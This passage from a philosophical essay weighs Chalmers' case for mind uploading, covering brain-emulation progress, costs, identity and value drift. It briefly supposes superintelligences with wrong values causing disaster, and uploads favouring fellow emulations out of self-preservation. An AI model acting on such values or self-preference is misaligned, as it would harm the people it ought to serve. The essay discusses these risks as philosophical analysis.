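4. Human values last as the uploads become more intelligent.

### Will emulation arrive in time?

In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He granted that research unconnected with brains might produce it first, and that trying to deter such research was probably unrealistic.

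Brain emulation has advanced since then, mostly in very small animals. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with some that their project leader, Schons, gives in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to synapses | Neurons recorded at once | Most advanced models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *C. elegans*, a worm | About 300 | Whole nervous system | About half | Basic behaviors |
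| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | Responses such as feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80 percent | Mostly single circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex | Up to 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex, mostly unchecked | Very small regions, in medical settings | Every neuron in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

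The human model is much simpler than a real brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. Even so, the supercomputer took two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity.

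Critics of the field often ask why nobody has emulated the worm, whose wiring researchers published in 1986. Schons answers that a crawling worm twists and swings its head too quickly for current software to follow its neurons, so it can be harder to record than some larger animals. This is a reasonable excuse, but it also shows that a wiring diagram is of little use for emulation without recordings of what the neurons do.

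Mapping the wiring has become much cheaper. It cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on small animals. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain could take 17 years and require at least $7 billion of human proofreading. Schons now thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to about twenty times its size, which lets ordinary light microscopes show the synapses, and an AI tool from Google has cut proofreading about 80-fold.

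Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain could take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also puts a human emulation project at $10 billion or more, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the goal as likely a few decades away. Schons warns that his cost estimates could easily be ten times too low and his date for a human emulation 20 to 50 years too early. His cost estimate for a human emulation looks optimistic, since his own extrapolation from current prices gives about $100 billion for the first human wiring diagram alone.

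Advanced AI will probably come before whole brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo written with help from an AI model, draws on the same research and predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, probably within five to ten. This is one person's forecast, but emulation would still come later even if the AGI date were several years too early. Schneider and Mandik cite an older survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, which would put the two technologies' arrivals close together.

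The first human emulation would also not be enough for Chalmers' plan. Schons expects early emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic human brains without any particular person's memories. Scanning would destroy the brain, whereas Chalmers trusts gradual replacement most, and these cost estimates don't include devices that could replace living neurons one at a time.

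### If AI comes first

A superintelligent AI could help build the uploads. The memo's author thinks it would quickly solve the software problems but would still have to preserve, slice, stain and image real tissue. With current expansion methods and faster microscopes, scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Engineers would also want to test the whole process on mice first, because a failed scan destroys the brain. The author's very optimistic estimate is six months from the arrival of AGI to the first human emulation, and the more realistic estimate is over a year.

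A year's delay would hardly matter to someone who only wants to upload eventually. But uploading could not make the first superintelligence safe, because that machine would already exist. People could wait for it to build the technology if its values were good, but if its values were wrong, Chalmers expects disaster, and nobody would get the chance to upload. So their future would depend on how well engineers had designed a machine that was not based on a human brain.

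Schons first became interested in brain emulation as a way to make AI safer. He hoped AI models that took their thought and behavior directly from human brains might share human values. He says he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing.

Chalmers proposes that designers could give the first advanced AIs a strong aversion to creating successors, study them, and decide whether to go on before building the next generation. This "cautious intelligence explosion" might last long enough for uploading to catch up. He calls the idea far from foolproof, and competition would push developers to skip it.

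There is also a question of how many people could upload. The memo's author estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At 20,000 chips each, the author's forecast of 40 million such chips in the world at the end of 2026 would run

40,000,000 / 20,000 = 2,000 people

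if they did nothing else. Emulating all eight billion humans would take 160 trillion chips, four million times as many. Better hardware and methods could reduce this enormously, and a superintelligence might find them. But the first uploads would be a tiny group, and they would run no faster than the people they left behind.

### What an emulation would have to copy

Even a complete wiring diagram may leave out much of what makes someone who they are. Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, points to *neuromodulators*, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. They can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm without altering any connections. In the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably also without changing the wiring.

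Mandelbaum thinks this leaves defenders of uploading with two options. They could accept that consciousness depends on biological machinery, in which case an upload might feel nothing. Or they could remain functionalists but say the relevant functions lie below the level of neurons, perhaps in the chemistry. That would remove one of emulation's main attractions, that engineers could copy the brain without understanding it in depth. He thinks uploading would be out of reach for a very long time if engineers had to copy the brain molecule by molecule.

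The second option is less damaging than he suggests. Schons already includes hormones, other modulating systems and some non-neuronal cells among the things an emulation must model. Expansion microscopy can show the wiring and also label particular proteins, with up to about 20 targets over successive rounds of staining. That would be too few if an accurate model needed hundreds of molecular labels, which Schons admits is possible.

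For the first option, Mandelbaum reports an argument by Ned Block. In a classic experiment, people briefly saw twelve letters in three rows. They could name three or four letters from any row the experimenter then picked, but only three or four in total if nobody picked a row. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve but could report only a few, so being conscious of something is not the same as having it available for report. This is a problem for theories that define consciousness by availability, such as *global workspace theory*, which says that a mental state is conscious when many other mental processes can use it. But it does not show that consciousness needs living cells, because uploads could also experience more than they could report.

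Mandelbaum also argues that unconscious uploads might be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires and therefore do nothing. This seems wrong for a faithful emulation. If the upload copies every process that gets a person out of bed in the morning, it will get up too, whether or not it feels anything. If it stayed in bed, the engineers would know they had left out something that affects behavior and could look for it, but a missing experience would be much harder to notice.

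### Interfaces and uploads

Brain-computer interfaces also join brains to machines, and people already use them. Unlike uploading, they leave the brain in place and working. The implanted electrode arrays that Schons describes usually record up to 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time, and they do not copy memories. Someone with such an implant has no special reason to ask whether they will survive it.

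An interface does not give Chalmers what he wants, because the neurons would still slow the person down. Schneider and Mandik say neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, roughly ten million times slower than a microprocessor cycles.

An interface could become an upload if the computer gradually took over the brain's work. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop called the Center for Mind Design that sells brain enhancements. Its products include "Human Calculator", which gives the customer a savant's mathematical ability, and "Merge", which moves all of the customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They provisionally advise against enhancements that replace the brain's material and prefer biological ones, such as genetic changes or treatments that make the brain last longer. This advice is sensible for someone who wants to stay alive,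 but a longer-lived brain would still fall behind the machines.

### Would you survive becoming superintelligent?

Schneider and Mandik tell a story in which you buy each brain enhancement as it comes out, and none of them looks fatal. You start with an internet connection in your retina and extra circuitry for working memory. By 2060, you have so little in common with unenhanced people that they seem intellectually disabled to you. By 2250, you run on silicon, and the only real difference between you and an ordinary AI is that you were once human.

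According to a biological theory of identity, you stopped existing when circuits had replaced too much of your brain. The new material may be harmless on a psychological theory, but changing your memories and personality too much could end your life even if you had kept all your neurons. Turner and Schneider compare knowingly giving up a property essential to your existence to suicide, no matter how intelligent the resulting being is.

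Chalmers' answer, as with uploading itself, is to go one component at a time and keep psychological continuity at each stage. Parfit's distinction between continuity and connectedness shows how much this could leave out. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each of ten upgrades preserved just half of your links to your original self. The chain would never break, but the share remaining at the end would be

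0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about a tenth of one percent. Parfit counted both relations as part of what matters. Chalmers' method could therefore preserve your identity on a psychological theory while losing most of what you wanted to preserve.

Chalmers compares the gap between humans and superintelligence to the gap between a mouse and a human, and this comparison illustrates the problem. If scientists enhanced a mouse a little every week until it could read philosophy, the enhanced animal would have an unbroken history going back to the original mouse. But it is hard to see what the mouse would have gained, because almost nothing it cared about would remain.

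An optimist can reply that every adult was once a baby with no more idea of adult life than the mouse has of philosophy, yet growing up was good for the baby. This is a good reply to the claim that radical change must be fatal. But a baby has no long-term plans or friendships to lose, and an adult who wants to live beside superintelligent machines presumably wants to keep some of theirs.

Slow enhancement could protect people if they had time to stop between upgrades. Someone could live for several years after each upgrade, check that they still cared about what had mattered to them, and then decide whether to continue. But the machines would keep improving in the meantime. Chalmers wants to enhance himself to keep up with them, and the faster he has to change, the less his gradual method protects him.

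Some psychological theorists think survival also requires a *narrative*, an account of your life that connects its different periods. Turner and Schneider discuss *lifelogs*, in which wearable cameras record a person's days and software edits the pictures into a story. Lifelogs might strengthen a person's connection with their past by reminding them of forgotten events. But if survival requires people to make sense of their own lives, leaving that work to a machine might weaken the connection. An enhanced upload could remember its human childhood perfectly and still not regard it as its own.

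### Would human values last?

Chalmers admits that starting with human values does not guarantee keeping them. In a crisis, even well-meaning systems might have to create a powerful successor before they had time to get its values right. Enhancement can also have unforeseen effects. He adds that humans would probably not survive in the long run in a world run by systems that were indifferent to human existence, even if those systems were not hostile.

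Chalmers also considers whether becoming more intelligent would change an upload's values. David Hume thought a being could be perfectly rational whatever it valued. Immanuel Kant thought some values were more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, uploads might reject some of our values as they became more intelligent, perhaps for good reasons. Chalmers leans toward Hume's view, on which greater intelligence would not necessarily make uploads kind or change their values.

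A fault in the emulation could also change the upload's values. An upload has to go on learning, so engineers must copy both the current strengths of its synapses and the rules by which they change. According to the memo, these rules are the most uncertain part of the project, because they depend on molecular processes that nobody can yet track in a living brain over days. If the copied rules contained small errors, the upload would still wake up recognizably like the original person, and a test on the first day would not detect the fault. But its moods, habits of learning and personality could slowly drift, as they might in someone who took a drug for years.

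Even uploads that kept their values might not protect everyone. Chalmers expects that the ordinary wish for self-preservation could lead emulations to care more about other emulations than about biological people. Designers could also run many copies of one person or adjust an emulation's values after starting it. If only a few thousand people could upload at first, their values would be the ones that lasted.

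The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. The same worry applies to greatly enhanced uploads, since they would be superintelligent machines to the people who had not uploaded.

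### A replacement that looks like survival

Suppose that nearly everyone uploads and Chalmers is wrong that uploads can be conscious. The uploads would still work, fall in love and debate whether they were conscious, and most would say that they were. Integration would appear to have succeeded, even though the uploads experienced nothing.

If the uploads are conscious but are not the people they came from, the result is less bleak. Everyone who uploaded has died, but their successors have real lives, possibly very good ones. In some ways this resembles the way one generation already replaces another over a century. But parents do not have to die to have children, and they know that their children are other people. The uploads would all remember choosing to upload and would believe that they had survived.

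Neither mistake would be corrected, because the uploads would report success either way. Agar's wager concerned one person's choice, but if a whole population made the same bet and lost, the people harmed might no longer exist to report it.

Turner and Schneider think tests could at least detect some failures of consciousness. In their "chip test", patients receive a chip in place of brain tissue, and that kind of chip fails if they report losing some of their experience. As with Watanabe's artificial hemisphere, a pass would prove much less than a failure. They accept that no similar test could show which theory of personal identity is true.

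They therefore recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to require companies to tell customers about the dispute over identity, much as drug companies disclose medical risks. Customers might also see a counselor, as many American patients do before genetic testing. These measures would help people who were free to refuse uploading, but they would help less if everyone who refused lost their job to an upload a thousand times faster, because competition would favor those who worried least about dying. Keeping a large biological population that could live well without uploading would protect people from that pressure and limit the damage if the optimists were wrong.

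### Might we be simulated already?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz doubts that humans will ever face this choice. His argument, as Chalmers reports it, starts from an idea of Nick Bostrom's. If superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings probably already exist and run many simulations of people like us. Simulated people would then outnumber unsimulated people, so we are probably simulated. Our creators would not want us to build a superintelligence that could threaten them, so they will probably destroy us first. On this argument, either a singularity is unlikely, or one has probably already happened and we will not have our own.

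Unlike an upload, a simulated person need not come from a particular person's brain. But if Prinz is right, our minds already run on a computer, and computers can support consciousness. His argument does not give uploaders independent evidence of this, because it works only if simulated people are conscious. If they were not, our own consciousness would show that we are not simulated.

Chalmers replies that most simulations will probably run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might start millions of universes at once, leave them running overnight, and collect statistics at the end. A simulation that nobody watches or communicates with has little chance to influence its creators, so they would have no need to destroy it. He concludes that our future would then be unthreatened. This seems too quick, because the creators could still switch the simulation off once they had collected their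 statistics.

Prinz also mentions ordinary ways humans might destroy themselves first, such as disease, weapons and environmental damage. Chalmers allows for these, since he claims only that there will be a singularity if nothing of the kind prevents it.

Dainton's symposium paper also discusses the possibility that we live in a simulation. If simulated people are conscious, whoever runs the simulation kills them by ending it, and giving them painful lives is as bad as doing the same to anyone else.

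Engineers will face a version of this question long before uploading works for humans. The memo's author expects them to emulate at least one complete mouse first, plausibly many, and perhaps monkeys. Early versions will contain mistakes, and wrong learning rules could push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter. Anyone who trusts Chalmers' arguments enough to upload has reason to think that some of these emulated animals, and the first human emulations, could suffer.
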